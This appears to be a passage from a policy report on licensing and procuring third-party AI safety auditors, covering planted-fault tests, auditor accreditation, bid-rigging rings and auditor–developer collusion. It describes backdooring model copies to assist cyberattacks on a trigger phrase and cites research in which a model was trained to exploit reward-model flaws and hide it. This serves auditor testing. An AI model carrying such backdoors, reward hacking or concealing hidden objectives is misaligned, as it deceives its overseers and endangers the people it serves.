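Illinois has no registry or accreditation for auditors, and no board that admits or disciplines them. The Malackowskis, in The Korea Times, paraphrase its entire qualification standard as requiring that an auditor work consistently with generally accepted auditing standards, have "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who are technically expert in frontier model safety, and share no financial interest with the developer.

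The clause leaves the first judgement of an auditor's competence to the company about to be audited. A firm might claim to qualify because it once worked with a few well-known researchers, and nobody would have to approve that claim before the audit began.

Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, and California should have published its criteria for IVOs by then. An Illinois company could choose a Californian IVO to make its choice easier to defend. If many companies did this, California's criteria would become a national standard without any other state adopting them.

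### Standards an accreditor could use

An accreditor needs standards to compare an auditor's procedures with, and AI has few established ones. Brown calls the field "the Wild West" because no firm standard defines what counts as sufficient testing. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only where suitable ones exist.

The most official guide for third-party evaluators so far is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It completed the guide, its first on best practice, around the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

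Under the guide, an evaluator first decides what the test is for and defines the ability it will measure. The evaluator then picks existing benchmarks that are hard enough to separate strong models, and considers whether the model may have seen the questions during training. The next step is "capability elicitation", which means adjusting the prompts and other conditions until the model performs as well as it can. An evaluator that skips this step may report that a model lacks a dangerous ability when better prompts or conditions would have revealed it. If software marks the answers, the evaluator should compare a representative sample with human marking.

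Several of these steps leave records, such as a written definition, a log of prompt changes and a set of answers marked by people. An accreditor could inspect these records even if it could not run the test, so the guide is a reasonable basis for accreditation.

However, the guide covers only automated tests that already exist. It excludes adversarial testing, tests of agents, studies of how models tend to behave, experiments on human uplift, building new tests and interpreting the results. The EU's contractors may have to do many of these things. An auditor could follow the guide perfectly and still be poor at most of the work a public buyer needs. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

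The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, addresses a different part of accreditation in its AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for access, transparency and independence in outside evaluations. A buyer could write such conditions into a contract to help a good auditor resist pressure. They would do little to expose a bad auditor, because an auditor can be independent and open about its methods but still be unable to find problems.

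Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialties. Specialties matter because a firm that tests biological risks well may know little about cyberattacks. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would be well suited to running performance tests, since it could spread the cost over many buyers.

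### How a planted-fault test works

A planted fault is a flaw that the tester deliberately builds into a model. For example, a government institute could train a copy of a model to help with cyberattacks whenever a request contains a certain phrase. It would make several copies with different faults, confirm that its own staff can trigger each one, and mix in some copies without faults. Every candidate would get the same access, computing budget and number of days. The institute would give credit only for faults that a candidate both described and demonstrated, and subtract marks for false alarms. Without that penalty, a candidate could pass by reporting every fault it could think of.

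In the illustration from the first section, a thorough auditor finds a fault 80% of the time and a cursory one 30%. If the auditor has the same chance p of finding each of n planted faults, and needs to find at least m of them, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k faults out of n.

| Illustration (invented figures) | Thorough auditors that pass | Cursory auditors that pass | Chance that a passing auditor is thorough | Buyer's expected net value, before the cost of the test |
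|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 50% | €0.42m |
| 5 faults, pass mark 3 | 94% | 16% | 85% | €0.84m |
| 10 faults, pass mark 6 | 97% | 5% | 95% | €0.96m |
| 10 faults, pass mark 7 | 88% | 1% | 99% | €1.01m |

If 200 candidates take a test with ten planted faults and a pass mark of six, and half of them are thorough, about 97 thorough auditors and five cursory ones pass. This means 95% of those left are thorough. The buyer then picks one at random and pays it €0.9m, as in the random draw described earlier. The buyer nets €1.02m if the auditor is thorough and loses €0.18m if not, which averages €0.96m. Because the tester knows which faults are present, the test results change the odds that an auditor is thorough far more than a single clean report, which barely changed them.

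About half of the candidates pass the test, so the buyer has to test two on average to find one it can hire. For a single audit, the ten-fault test is worth using only if it costs less than about €0.28m per candidate. Using ten faults instead of five is worthwhile only if each extra fault adds less than about €11,000 to the cost of testing a candidate. A buyer that needs one audit might reasonably settle for five faults, while a group of governments that accept each other's results could afford ten or more.

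A stricter pass mark can leave the buyer with too few bidders. Seven looks better than six in the table because the table is based on the assumption that the buyer can always find another candidate. If only three thorough auditors exist, the chance of excluding at least one of them is 10% with a pass mark of six and 32% with a pass mark of seven. In biology, where few organisations bid, losing one good auditor could leave the buyer with no competition.

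The result also depends on how many of the candidates are thorough. If only one in ten is, passing the ten-fault test raises the chance that a candidate is thorough from 10% to 69%, still far below 95%. Nearly a third of the licensed auditors would be cursory.

The faults must also differ from one another, because the calculation assumes that finding one doesn't change the chance of finding the next. In the worst case, all ten are so alike that an auditor finds either all of them or none. The test is then no more informative than a test with a single fault. It passes 80% of thorough auditors and 30% of cursory ones, and a pass raises the chance that an auditor is thorough to only 73%.

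### Evidence that such a test can be built

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a small test of auditing teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring systems used to train models, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then searched for the problem without knowing what it was. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included attacks on the model's behaviour, analysis of its inner workings and searches of its training data.

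The fourth team failed, but it could only query the model and had no access to the training data. It may have failed more because of this limited access than because of a lack of skill. A licensing test that gives generous access could approve auditors who would find much less in a real audit, if the company allows only black-box access. The buyer should give candidates roughly the access they will have on the job, or run the test at two levels of access and report both results.

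One model and four teams are far too few to set a pass mark. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which the models do not disclose when asked. It was built to compare auditing tools, but it suggests that making many test models is no longer the hard part. Nobody yet knows how the 80% and 30% in the illustration compare with the detection rates of real auditing firms. A government could start by testing a few organisations, with no consequences for the results, to learn how much their detection rates differ.

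The Malackowskis argue that in other industries someone first found a way to measure a product, such as grading grain or testing electrical goods, and a profession then formed around the measurement. California is trying to define the profession before the measurement is settled, so it might have to revise its first licences once it learns what good auditors can find.

### How a weak auditor could pass

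Planted faults may not resemble real ones. A researcher who trains a fault into a model over a few days may leave traces that a fault from ordinary training would not. Candidates could learn to look for those traces, and the test would then select firms good at finding planted faults. One remedy is to include faults that earlier audits found in real models, provided the developers agree to share them and the candidates do not recognise them.

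An auditor can also send its best people to the test and its juniors to the audit. Requiring the people who passed to do the audit would help, but they can still make less effort once they have the contract. In the illustration, a cursory auditor saves €0.5m on each audit. If it made a full effort in the test, it would pass as often as a thorough one. If the licence then brought it three contracts at €0.9m, it would make €1.5m in profit from cursory work, probably more than the cost of that effort. The test is therefore better at revealing skill than diligence, and a buyer that worries about diligence also needs re-checks after the award.

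Leaks are the easiest way to spoil a test. If a cursory auditor learns three of the ten faults in advance, it needs to find only three of the other seven, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 35%. In a field this small, staff move between the firms that sit the test and the institutes that write it, and even an honest researcher who changes jobs takes some of the answers along. The tester therefore has to keep making new faults and retiring old ones, which makes the test a continuing expense.

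Public benchmarks such as *AuditBench* are useful for practice but make poor exams, because auditors can study the test cases in advance. The network's guide gives similar advice about ordinary benchmarks, since a model trained on the questions will score too well.

### What the checks cost competition

Every check excludes some auditors, possibly including good ones. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, raised a related concern about an earlier version of AB 1405. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the group said that the auditing industry was still developing and that audits are costly. Software companies would pay for many of these audits, so they have an interest in keeping the rules light, but rules can easily shut newcomers out of a young industry by accident.

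In the earlier example of Hackenbrack and Shor's formula, the expected price was €0.8m with five bidders and €1m with two. A check that removes three of the five bidders would therefore cost the buyer roughly €0.2m per audit. That could be worthwhile for a planted-fault test that raises the buyer's net value by €0.54m, but not for paperwork that removes the same number of bidders without helping the buyer distinguish thorough auditors from cursory ones.

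Experience requirements are the criteria most likely to protect incumbents. Illinois's requirement that auditors demonstrate competence seems sensible, but if it comes to mean past work on frontier models, developers will have a large say in who qualifies because they control access to those models.

Established professions may also get an easier route. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids regulating the same firm twice, but it lets accounting firms rely on a code that was not written for testing AI, while specialist evaluators must meet the new rules directly. Certified public accountants did the substandard audits that GAO found in the 1980s, so a licence did not guarantee careful work.

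The companies under audit may also help write the rules. SB 813 requires the agency to set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know which tests are realistic. But their employers would benefit from criteria that exclude the more troublesome auditors, so the agency should probably not let the engineers help design any planted faults.

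Computing costs can keep out small organisations. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits for running models, which OpenAI provided for free. A planted-fault test could be much smaller, but a newcomer without free credits might still be unable to afford it, so the tester should supply the computing. The November report in California would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. Companies that must have audits may pay the surcharge, but it would make voluntary audits less attractive.

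A buyer can discourage weak candidates at little cost to good ones by requiring a deposit that is refunded to those who pass the test. Suppose the audit fee is €1m, the deposit is €30,000, and an auditor that passes the ten-fault test has a 50% chance of getting the contract. A cursory auditor will probably fail, so it can expect only about €14,000 in profit from entering but loses about €29,000 of deposit on average, and it does better to stay away. A thorough auditor can expect about €48,000 in profit and loses only €1,000 of deposit on average. This works only if the answers stay secret and a cursory auditor cannot pass by making a special effort. A very small non-profit might also need help to pay the deposit.

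The checks do not need to be equally strict for every job. For running an existing benchmark, a buyer could accept any registered auditor that follows the network's guide, and rerun part of the benchmark on its own. A planted-fault test is easier to justify for adversarial testing, where a careless auditor can do the most harm and few useful records would reveal the carelessness. The test can also help newcomers. A firm with no famous staff and no past work inside a laboratory has little to put in a tender, but if it finds eight out of ten planted faults, it has better evidence of its skill than most established rivals can offer.

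## Collusion among bidders and how to detect it

A buyer that accepts bids only from auditors that have passed a test may end up with three or four bidders, and a group that small can easily agree in advance who will win. Economists call bidders who do this a bidding ring. The award rules described so far give little protection against one, because they all assume that bidders prepare their bids separately.

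### How a bidding ring works

The members of a bidding ring choose a winner, and the others either stay out or submit "cover bids" designed to lose. In 2023, ten British demolition and asbestos-removal firms were fined more than £60m in total for such arrangements. *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), a policy paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes how one firm sent a rival its own pricing document and told it to "go some 8% to 10% above this" and to offer a longer schedule. It told another rival to go 10% to 12% above. A client looking at only one tender would have little reason to doubt bids like these.

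Firms that agree to lose usually want something in return, which may simply be a turn at winning. According to Cartel Damage Claims' *Spain* (2022), twelve Spanish road-maintenance firms used a points system between 2014 and 2018. They sorted tenders into groups, assigned points to each group, and spent the points according to the discounts they offered. Colluding firms can also divide the market by customer, region or lot. Four British makers of water tanks marked each customer A, B or C to show which firm would "have" it.

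The winner can also pay the losers. Five of the demolition firms agreed to such compensation, in one case more than £500,000, and some used false invoices to hide it. A subcontract is a safer way to hide the payment, because the loser can do a little real work for a generous fee.

Suppose three thorough auditors, A, B and C, could do the audit in the report's running illustration for €0.90m, €0.95m and €1.00m.

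| Illustration (invented figures) | Buyer pays | A's profit | B's profit | C's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three compete | just under €0.95m | just under €0.05m | 0 | 0 |
| A wins for the ring and gives B and C padded subcontracts | €1.2m | €0.1m | €0.1m | €0.1m |
| B breaks the agreement and undercuts A | just under €1.2m | 0 | just under €0.25m | 0 |

The ring costs the buyer €0.25m. The buyer might never notice, since a thorough audit at €1.2m still gives it a net value of €0.72m, which is more than it would get from a cursory auditor at cost.

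B can earn almost €0.25m by cheating once, or €0.1m from each tender in which the ring holds together. If one betrayal ends the ring, staying loyal earns B more only if it expects at least three such tenders, including this one. A ring is therefore easier to sustain when a government announces an audit every year than when it buys only one.

### Would AI evaluators form a ring?

No bid-rigging case among AI evaluators has come to light, but the market has several features that the CMA associates with collusion. Few firms can do the work, new ones need a track record or accreditation, and the same buyers return with similar contracts. People in the field often share a professional background and meet at industry events, which makes it easier for competitors to build trust.

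Overlapping consortia add to the risk of collusion. It is ordinary practice for an organisation to work in two teams on the same tender, as FAR.AI does on the EU tender, but that organisation may learn both teams' rates and staffing plans. If the teams later bid against each other, it could pass this information between them without a secret meeting.

Other features make a ring harder to run. New firms keep arriving, and an outsider that refuses to join can undercut the agreed price. Auditors' skills also differ, and one that already owns good biology tests would give up a lot by taking turns, because it would win most biology tenders anyway. The CMA warns that firms may rig bids to replace lost revenue when a market declines, but demand for AI evaluation is rising fast.

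Non-profits with a safety mission have less to gain from a high price, but they may collude without realising it. Two groups of researchers who know each other could agree that one will bid for the biology contract and the other for the cyberattack contract, to save scarce staff time. They might see this as sensible coordination, but it could be an illegal division of the market if both would otherwise have bid for both contracts.

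Joint bids are often lawful and useful. If one organisation understands pathogens and another can get the best performance out of a model, each may be unable to do the audit alone, so their joint bid adds a competitor. But if each member could have bid separately, a joint bid may reduce competition. Spain's competition authority fined 13 companies in Asturias that had abused temporary joint ventures to share out cement contracts, according to PYMNTS.

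### The Big Four and the Italian audit tender

The closest real case involves the four largest accounting networks. In 2015 Consip, the Italian government's central purchasing body, advertised contracts worth up to about €66m to support the public authorities that audit EU-funded programmes. The Italian Competition Authority's *Consip call for tender* (2017) announced fines of more than €23m on firms belonging to Deloitte, KPMG, EY and PwC for dividing up the nine lots. The fines ranged from €1.5m for PwC to €8.6m for EY, according to The Accountant.

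The authority described the pattern as a "checkerboard". Each network offered a large discount on the lots it wanted, and on the others it either stayed out or made an offer that could not win. The large discounts were between 30% and 32.3%, and the small ones were around 10% to 15%. No two networks offered a large discount on the same lot. Competition Law Review's *The Italian Competition Authority targets an alleged bid rigging conspiracy* (2016) notes that the four networks were the only bidders to offer different prices for different lots.

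Quality counted for 70 of the 100 points in this tender, and the ring exploited the 30 points for price. These depended partly on the average discount, and a low average made a large discount less valuable. Cover bids with small discounts could therefore protect the chosen winner from a cheaper outsider, according to the Consiglio di Stato (2020), Italy's highest administrative court.

In an invented formula of the same type, the highest discount earns 30 points and a discount equal to the average earns 27. Discounts between the two earn a proportional number of points, and a discount below the average earns 27 times its ratio to the average. If the ring's chosen winner offers 31% and an outsider offers 40%, the ring's bidder gets 23.6 points and trails by 6.4. Two cover bids at 12% lower the average to 23.75%, which raises the ring's bidder to 28.3 points and cuts the gap to 1.7. A slightly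 better quality mark would then close the gap.

The investigators also had documents showing that in October 2014, before Consip had published the tender, partners at EY and PwC emailed their own colleagues that the four networks had agreed to meet about it. A partner at Deloitte's consulting firm then emailed the other networks to set up a meeting that December, where they exchanged information on past contracts. An EY file written before the bids went in divided the lots by "competence" and "interest". After the results, a PwC partner complained that an outsider, Lattanzio, had upset "the balance".

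The ring only partly succeeded. Its members came first in five of the nine lots, and PwC came first in none. EY received poor technical marks, while Lattanzio did very well. Scoring bids on quality did not prevent the ring, but it allowed a good outsider to disrupt its plan.

Deloitte & Touche, the Italian firm that appealed, argued that it had priced the lots differently for ordinary business reasons. The judges were not convinced, because the firm had offered almost the same technical proposal nearly everywhere and had shown little interest in a lot worth considerably more than one it tried hard to win. In a later Consip tender, the big networks' discounts were much higher and did overlap.

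A regional court had agreed in 2018 that there was collusion but told the authority to recalculate Deloitte & Touche's fine, partly because the ring had won only five lots. In October 2020 the Consiglio di Stato overturned that order and rejected the firm's appeal in full. Its judgment also limits the use of statistics. Similar conduct by several firms proves collusion only if there is no other plausible explanation, and in this case the emails made the innocent explanations hard to believe.

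### Spain's consulting networks

The Spanish scheme was cruder and lasted far longer. In May 2021 Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, fined 22 consulting companies €5.87m and several of their executives another €439,000 (CNMC, 2021). It found that two networks, one northern and one national, had rigged tenders between 2008 and 2018. It linked at least 101 tenders to the northern network and 72 to the national one.

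In most of these purchases, a public body invited a small number of firms to bid without advertising the job. The firm that wanted the contract would email the other invited firms and ask them to bid high or decline, and they agreed without asking why. Sometimes it also wrote their bids, or their letters declining the invitation. Many of the managers knew and trusted each other, and some had once been colleagues.

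Deloitte's Spanish consulting firm received the largest fine, €3.99m. The authority's staff had first proposed fines totalling €47m, including €17.2m for Deloitte, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. The companies had two months to appeal to the National Court, which may since have changed the authority's findings.

Companies from the Deloitte network appear in both cases, and other companies in that network now hold AI evaluation contracts in Britain and the United States. These are separate national firms, and the old cases are not evidence against them. The cases do show that professional reputation and expensive compliance departments do not keep firms out of bidding rings. More recently, CNMC (2026) announced in February that it was investigating 11 engineering consultancies for allegedly sharing out public contracts, though it has not found them guilty.

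The way firms were invited to bid in the Spanish tenders helped the ring. British call-off contracts carry a similar risk if only two or three of the listed suppliers can do the job.

### How close together the bids are

A collusion screen is a statistical test that flags bids unlikely to come from independent competitors. The simplest one measures how far apart the bids are, using the coefficient of variation:

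CV = s / b̄

Here s is the standard deviation of the bids and b̄ is their average. Bids of €1.00m, €1.03m and €1.05m have a CV of about 2.5%, while bids of €0.80m, €1.00m and €1.30m have a CV of about 24%. Independent firms have different costs and make different guesses about their rivals, so their bids should be fairly spread out. If firms instead start from one agreed price and add a few per cent, their bids will be close together. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, the economist David Imhof found that bids for road contracts were much closer during a known cartel than after it collapsed.

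The test would probably have missed the Italian ring. One price with a 31% discount and three with a 12% discount have a CV of about 11%, which would look competitive in many markets. The bids are suspicious because the losing ones are close together and far from the winning one. A second statistic measures this by dividing the gap between the two lowest bids by the standard deviation of the losing bids.

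| Illustration (invented bids) | CV | Gap to runner-up ÷ spread of losing bids |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 109, 111 (cover bids 9% and 11% above the winner) | 5.5% | 6.4 |
| 80, 100, 130 (independent bids) | 24% | 0.9 |

Both statistics can have innocent explanations in AI testing. Two auditors that plan to hire the same laboratory and rent computing from the same company share much of their costs, so their honest bids could be close. A specialist with ready-made tests can bid far less than two rivals that would have to build them.

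### Whether the losing bids follow costs

In 1993 the economists Robert Porter and Douglas Zona proposed detecting collusion by looking mainly at the losing bids. In an honest tender, the second and third-ranked bids should depend on the same factors as the winning bid. A road builder with a nearby depot and idle machines should generally bid less than one that is far away and busy. A cover bidder has no reason to base its bid on its costs, because it only needs to lose.

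They estimated how well measurable cost factors predict the order of the bids. If xᵢ stands for the cost factors of firm i and β for the weight of each factor, the chance that firm i is the lowest of a group is

P(i is lowest) = exp(βxᵢ) / Σ exp(βxⱼ), summed over all firms j in the group

The researcher estimates β, the effect of firms' costs on how their bids rank, once from who came first and again from the order of the remaining bids. If everyone competed, the two estimates should agree. Porter and Zona studied highway contracts on Long Island, some of which a ring had rigged. Costs explained both the winner and the order of the losing bids among firms outside the ring, but they did not explain the order of the ring's losing bids.

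A buyer of AI audits would need to know what drives each auditor's costs, such as existing tests, available staff and computing credits. It could ask bidders to break down their prices. If an auditor with finished biology tests charges more for test development than one starting from nothing, the buyer has reason to ask why. But the auditor might have bid high because it was busy with another client and did not much want the job.

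### Missing near-ties and repeated winners

Chassang and colleagues (2022) found that very close finishes were too rare in Japanese public tenders. For each bid, they calculated its distance from the lowest rival bid. In a competitive market, some of these distances should be close to zero, but their data had a gap around zero.

The gap just above the winning bid is suspicious because it suggests that firms could earn more by bidding higher. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit costs a firm €0.90m and that a bid of €1.00m gives it a 30% chance of winning. Its expected profit is €30,000. If rivals almost never bid just above the winner, raising the bid to €1.02m might reduce its chance only to 29%, which would increase its expected profit to €34,800. A firm seeking its own profit should keep raising its bids until the gap closes. If many firms pass up that extra profit for years,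 they are probably not competing. A ring has a motive to maintain the gap, since it prevents a cover bidder from winning by mistake.

This screen works without cost data or a theory of what each firm knew, but it requires many bids because a gap in the distribution is not visible in a small sample.

Kei Kawai and Jun Nakabayashi used another unusual rule in Japanese procurement to look for collusion. If every bid for a construction contract was above a secret maximum price, the firms bid again. When the two lowest bids in the first round were almost equal, luck largely decided which firm came first, so competing firms should often have swapped places in the second round. The second and third firms did swap often when their bids were similarly close, but the first firm nearly always stayed first.

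Even a small sample of tenders could be informative. If two honest firms are equally likely to bid lower in the second round, the first-round leader has about a 0.1% chance of staying ahead in ten out of ten tenders. Few AI tenders have a second round of prices, but a buyer that asks the finalists for improved offers should keep both sets, because a leader that always stays ahead, however narrow its lead, is worth a closer look.

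### Groups in average-bid auctions

Where the bid nearest an average wins, a ring may show up as a cluster of similar bids. In the earlier example of Italy's average-bid rule, ten firms offered discounts of between 10% and 40%, and the one that offered 20% won. Suppose the firms that offered 10, 12, 14 and 24% form a ring. If the first three offer 26% instead, the threshold rises from 20.7% to 25.5%, and the fourth wins with its 24%. The buyer gets a larger discount than before, so a test for high prices alone would miss the ring.

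Timothy Conley and Francesco Decarolis (2016) designed tests for this kind of ring. They compared suspected groups with random groups of similar firms to see whether the suspected firms entered the same auctions more often and moved the average bid more. The tests did well on auctions in Turin where a court case had already revealed who belonged to which group. A buyer of AI audits can avoid the problem by using neither average-bid rules nor price formulas like Consip's.

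### Machine learning and false alarms

Martin Huber and David Imhof combined several of these statistics in one model. They trained it on Swiss tenders known to be rigged or competitive, and it learned which combinations of values separated the two groups. Competition authorities now use similar tools. According to the CMA, the CNMC's tool, BRAVA, has a reported success rate of at least 90%.

When rigging is rare, even an accurate screen for collusion can flag more honest tenders than rigged ones. Suppose 5% of tenders are rigged, and a screen flags 90% of those and clears 90% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 tenders, it flags 45 rigged ones and 95 honest ones, so only about a third of the flagged tenders are rigged. If 2% of all tenders are rigged, that share falls to 16%.

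The CMA also cites a 2026 study by Mihály Fazekas and colleagues, who trained a model on 73 proven cartels in seven European countries and applied it to about 3.3 million contracts. Around a third showed patterns associated with collusion, which is probably too high to be the true rate of bid rigging. When the CMA estimates the cost to British taxpayers, it assumes that collusion affects 2% of procurement, or 5% in its higher estimate. If 5% of the contracts in the study were rigged, at least 85% of those flagged would not involve collusion. The CMA's assumptions could be wrong, since fewer than a fifth of cartels may ever be caught, but they are so far below the study's figure that a flag is only a reason to investigate further.

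South Korea's experience supports this. Its screening system collects data from 1,042 public buyers and has helped to identify ten cases in eight years. Brazil's tool may be more relevant to audits because it also looks for copied text and checks the metadata of bid files. Bidders for AI audits submit long method statements, and a firm that writes its rivals' bids, as some did in Spain, may leave the same phrases or author's name in all of them. But two honest bidders might also share text if both used the same AI system to write their proposals.

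Wrongly flagging an honest bidder as a colluder matters more when there are few bidders. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, designed an auction that uses an imperfect classifier to flag suspected colluders. The auction serves the other bidders first, then offers the suspects whatever is left at the same price. They found that treating an honest bidder as a colluder does more damage than missing a real colluder. Their model covers the sale of many identical items, so the finding does not carry over directly to buying one audit. But a government that wrongly excludes one of three qualified biology evaluators loses a third of the market.

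### Why screens would struggle with AI audits

Most of these tests assume that the lowest price usually wins. When quality carries 70% of the marks, a firm can lose a tender on purpose by submitting a weak proposal at a good price. The demolition firms' cover bids were sometimes just less attractive offers. Price screens would not flag a weak proposal with a normal low price. The buyer should therefore run the tests on total scores as well as prices, and keep the quality marks of every losing bid. It should also look into why a strong auditor has suddenly written a poor method statement.

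There are also too few tenders to distinguish collusion from chance. If three equally good auditors compete honestly for three contracts, there is a 22% chance that each wins one, so an apparent rotation is weak evidence of collusion. A strict rotation over six contracts would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But a government that buys two audits a year would need three years to collect six contracts, and by then some of the firms might have merged, closed or changed what they do.

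Governments could pool their bidding records, but they would first have to keep them. The CMA complains that Britain publishes its awards but does not collect losing bids centrally, and Germany's economics ministry considers data on winners alone unreliable for detecting collusion. Several of DSIT's AI contract notices do not even give the number of bids.

Rings can also adapt to screening. Once firms know that a buyer looks for bunched prices, they can spread their bids out. They can also rank the losing bids by the firms' costs, or arrange an occasional near-tie. The CMA advises authorities to publish the results of their screening but not the methods. Each extra test still makes collusion more complicated, and firms that have to coordinate more details will probably leave more messages for investigators to find.

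### Collusion with normal-looking prices

Some collusion can't be detected by examining each firm's prices separately. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies bidders whose bids move together, although each bidder's own bids look exactly as they would under competition. The paper covers auctions in which the highest bid wins, but the same logic applies in reverse to tenders.

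Suppose each of two auditors is equally likely to bid any amount from €0.8m to €1.2m. The lower bid averages about €0.93m if they bid independently and €1.0m if they always submit identical bids. Identical bidding therefore makes the buyer pay about €67,000 more on average, even though neither auditor's average bid rises. A test applied to each firm's bids separately will flag these auditors no more often than honest ones, however many bids it covers.

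The firms' bids may be correlated even if the firms never agree on anything. Xu and colleagues had language models bid in simulated auctions and found that two copies of the same model, given different instructions, made slightly correlated bids even after allowing for the information both could see. Bids from different models were not correlated in this way. The correlation was only about 0.05, which is a reason for caution but not evidence of a large effect. The effect could matter if competing auditors let the same AI model set their prices.

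Comparing bidders in pairs can reveal the link between them in a simulation, but this is much harder in a real market. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from auctions on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network and found that many bidders moved together for lawful reasons, such as one operator running several accounts. More data did not help to distinguish these bidders from possible conspirators. The bidders in that market do not use language models, so the findings from the simulation and the real market support each other only by analogy.

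One proposal is for regulators to count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. This would be practical for AI audits, because a buyer with five bids could ask each bidder about shared owners, staff, subcontractors and pricing software. If three of the bids depend on the same people, the buyer has less competition than it thought, even if no one has done anything wrong.

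### Making tenders harder to rig

Because screens are weak in a small market, a buyer of AI audits should put most of its effort into designing the tender. The simplest measure is to require each bidder to sign a declaration that it prepared its offer independently and to list any contact it had with competitors about the tender. A determined ring will sign anyway, but the declaration removes the excuse that a friendly exchange of prices was innocent, and it prompts researchers who have never thought about competition law to read the rule. Consortium partners should declare their cooperation and explain why they did not bid separately.

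Bidders should also name their subcontractors in advance. The buyer could ban losing bidders from working for the winner, which would remove the easiest way to pay them for losing on purpose. But with so few specialists in the field, the ban might exclude the best biologist from the audit. A milder rule would let the winner hire a losing bidder only with the buyer's consent, at a price the buyer can compare with the work done.

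A maximum price limits how much a ring can gain. In the illustration with three auditors, a limit of €1.0m would cut the ring's total gain from €0.25m to €0.05m, leaving little to share among three firms. The buyer needs a good cost estimate, because none of the three would bid if the limit were below €0.9m.

Splitting a tender into lots can also make collusion easier. Consip's nine lots gave the four networks contracts to divide among themselves. Limiting the number of lots one firm can win, as Consip did in its later tender with a limit of four, helps rivals stay in the market, but it also makes sharing easier because no firm can win every lot. Having fewer lots than serious bidders and varying the lots between tenders would help, but this works poorly when each lot covers a different specialty, as in the EU's AI tender. A firm that bids only for the cyber lot may be following an agreement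 or may lack the expertise to bid for the biology lot.

New bidders are probably the best defence, as Lattanzio showed in Italy. Kudva and colleagues prove that in one standard type of auction, adding as many honest bidders as there are colluders offsets the efficiency lost to collusion. However, the CMA's *Public procurement in the national interest* (2026) reports that expensive bidding procedures and tests based on past contracts deter small and growing firms, while large firms employ specialists to deal with them. To attract new bidders, a buyer of AI audits could ask for a short first proposal and advertise openly instead of inviting the same three firms each time.

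Leniency encourages ring members to report each other by reducing the penalty for the one that confesses. In the Spanish case, PA Consulting's branch and its director each had their fines cut by 40%. In a ring of three, every member has to worry that one of the other two is already talking to the authorities. The incentive to confess is weaker if the firm can still lose its public contracts.

Britain can bar a company from all public contracts for up to five years for bid-rigging. That threat is frightening and credible for most consulting work, but AI auditors know that barring two of the three firms that can test for biological risks would leave the government with only one supplier. Spain found a partial solution. Indra, one of the consultancies, had its fine reduced by 10% because of its compliance programme, and according to Sotes, in *CNMC fines consulting firms with €6.3 million and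 grants reduction*, it also escaped the ban on public contracts. A buyer of AI audits could let a punished auditor keep bidding if it replaces the managers responsible and gives the competition authority access to its bid files.

If an official notices something odd, it is better to report it to the competition authority and keep every version of every bid. The CMA warns against asking the bidders about it, because a ring that knows it is under suspicion can destroy its emails.

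## Collusion between the auditor and the audited company

An auditor can win its contract in an honest tender and later soften its findings to please the company it examines. Economists have worked out which rewards and penalties would prevent this collusion, and a field experiment in India tested several remedies on working auditors. AI audits are a harder case because the favours an auditor might want from a developer, such as access to its next model, look like ordinary cooperation.

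### When a side deal fails

The economist Jean Tirole described the basic problem in 1986. A principal (here, the public buyer) hires a supervisor (the auditor) to find out something about an agent (the audited company). If the supervisor finds evidence that would harm the agent, the agent can pay the supervisor to hide it.

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, model collusion between a manager and the auditors shareholders use to check on the manager. An internal auditor is free but may collude, so shareholders may also want an external auditor, who costs money but is assumed never to collude. A buyer of AI audits cannot assume that external auditors are honest, so it has to work out what would make collusion unprofitable for them.

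Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault. Write G for what the company gains if nobody hears about it, R for the auditor's reward for reporting a fault that others can verify, q for the chance that a cover-up comes to light, and L for what the auditor then loses. An auditor that accepts a payment b for its silence gives up R and risks losing L, so it will want b to be more than R + qL. The company will not pay more than G. The two have nothing to agree on if

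R + qL ≥ G

| Illustration (invented figures): silence is worth €5m to the company | Auditor's loss needed, no reward | Auditor's loss needed, €1m reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of exposure | €50m | €40m |
| 25% chance of exposure | €20m | €16m |
| 50% chance of exposure | €10m | €8m |

Kofman and Lawarree found that heavier fines make collusion more expensive to prevent, because a manager who faces a heavier punishment can offer the auditor a larger bribe. In the illustration, if a government raised the fine for unsafe models enough to bring the value of silence to €10m, every loss in the column without a reward would double.

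Fining the company separately for the cover-up works better. If the company is fined F when the deal is exposed, the condition becomes R + q(L + F) ≥ G, so a €50m fine on the company deters the deal as well as a €50m loss for the auditor would. A large developer can pay that much, unlike a small auditor. It is hard to prove, however, that the company asked the auditor to stay silent.

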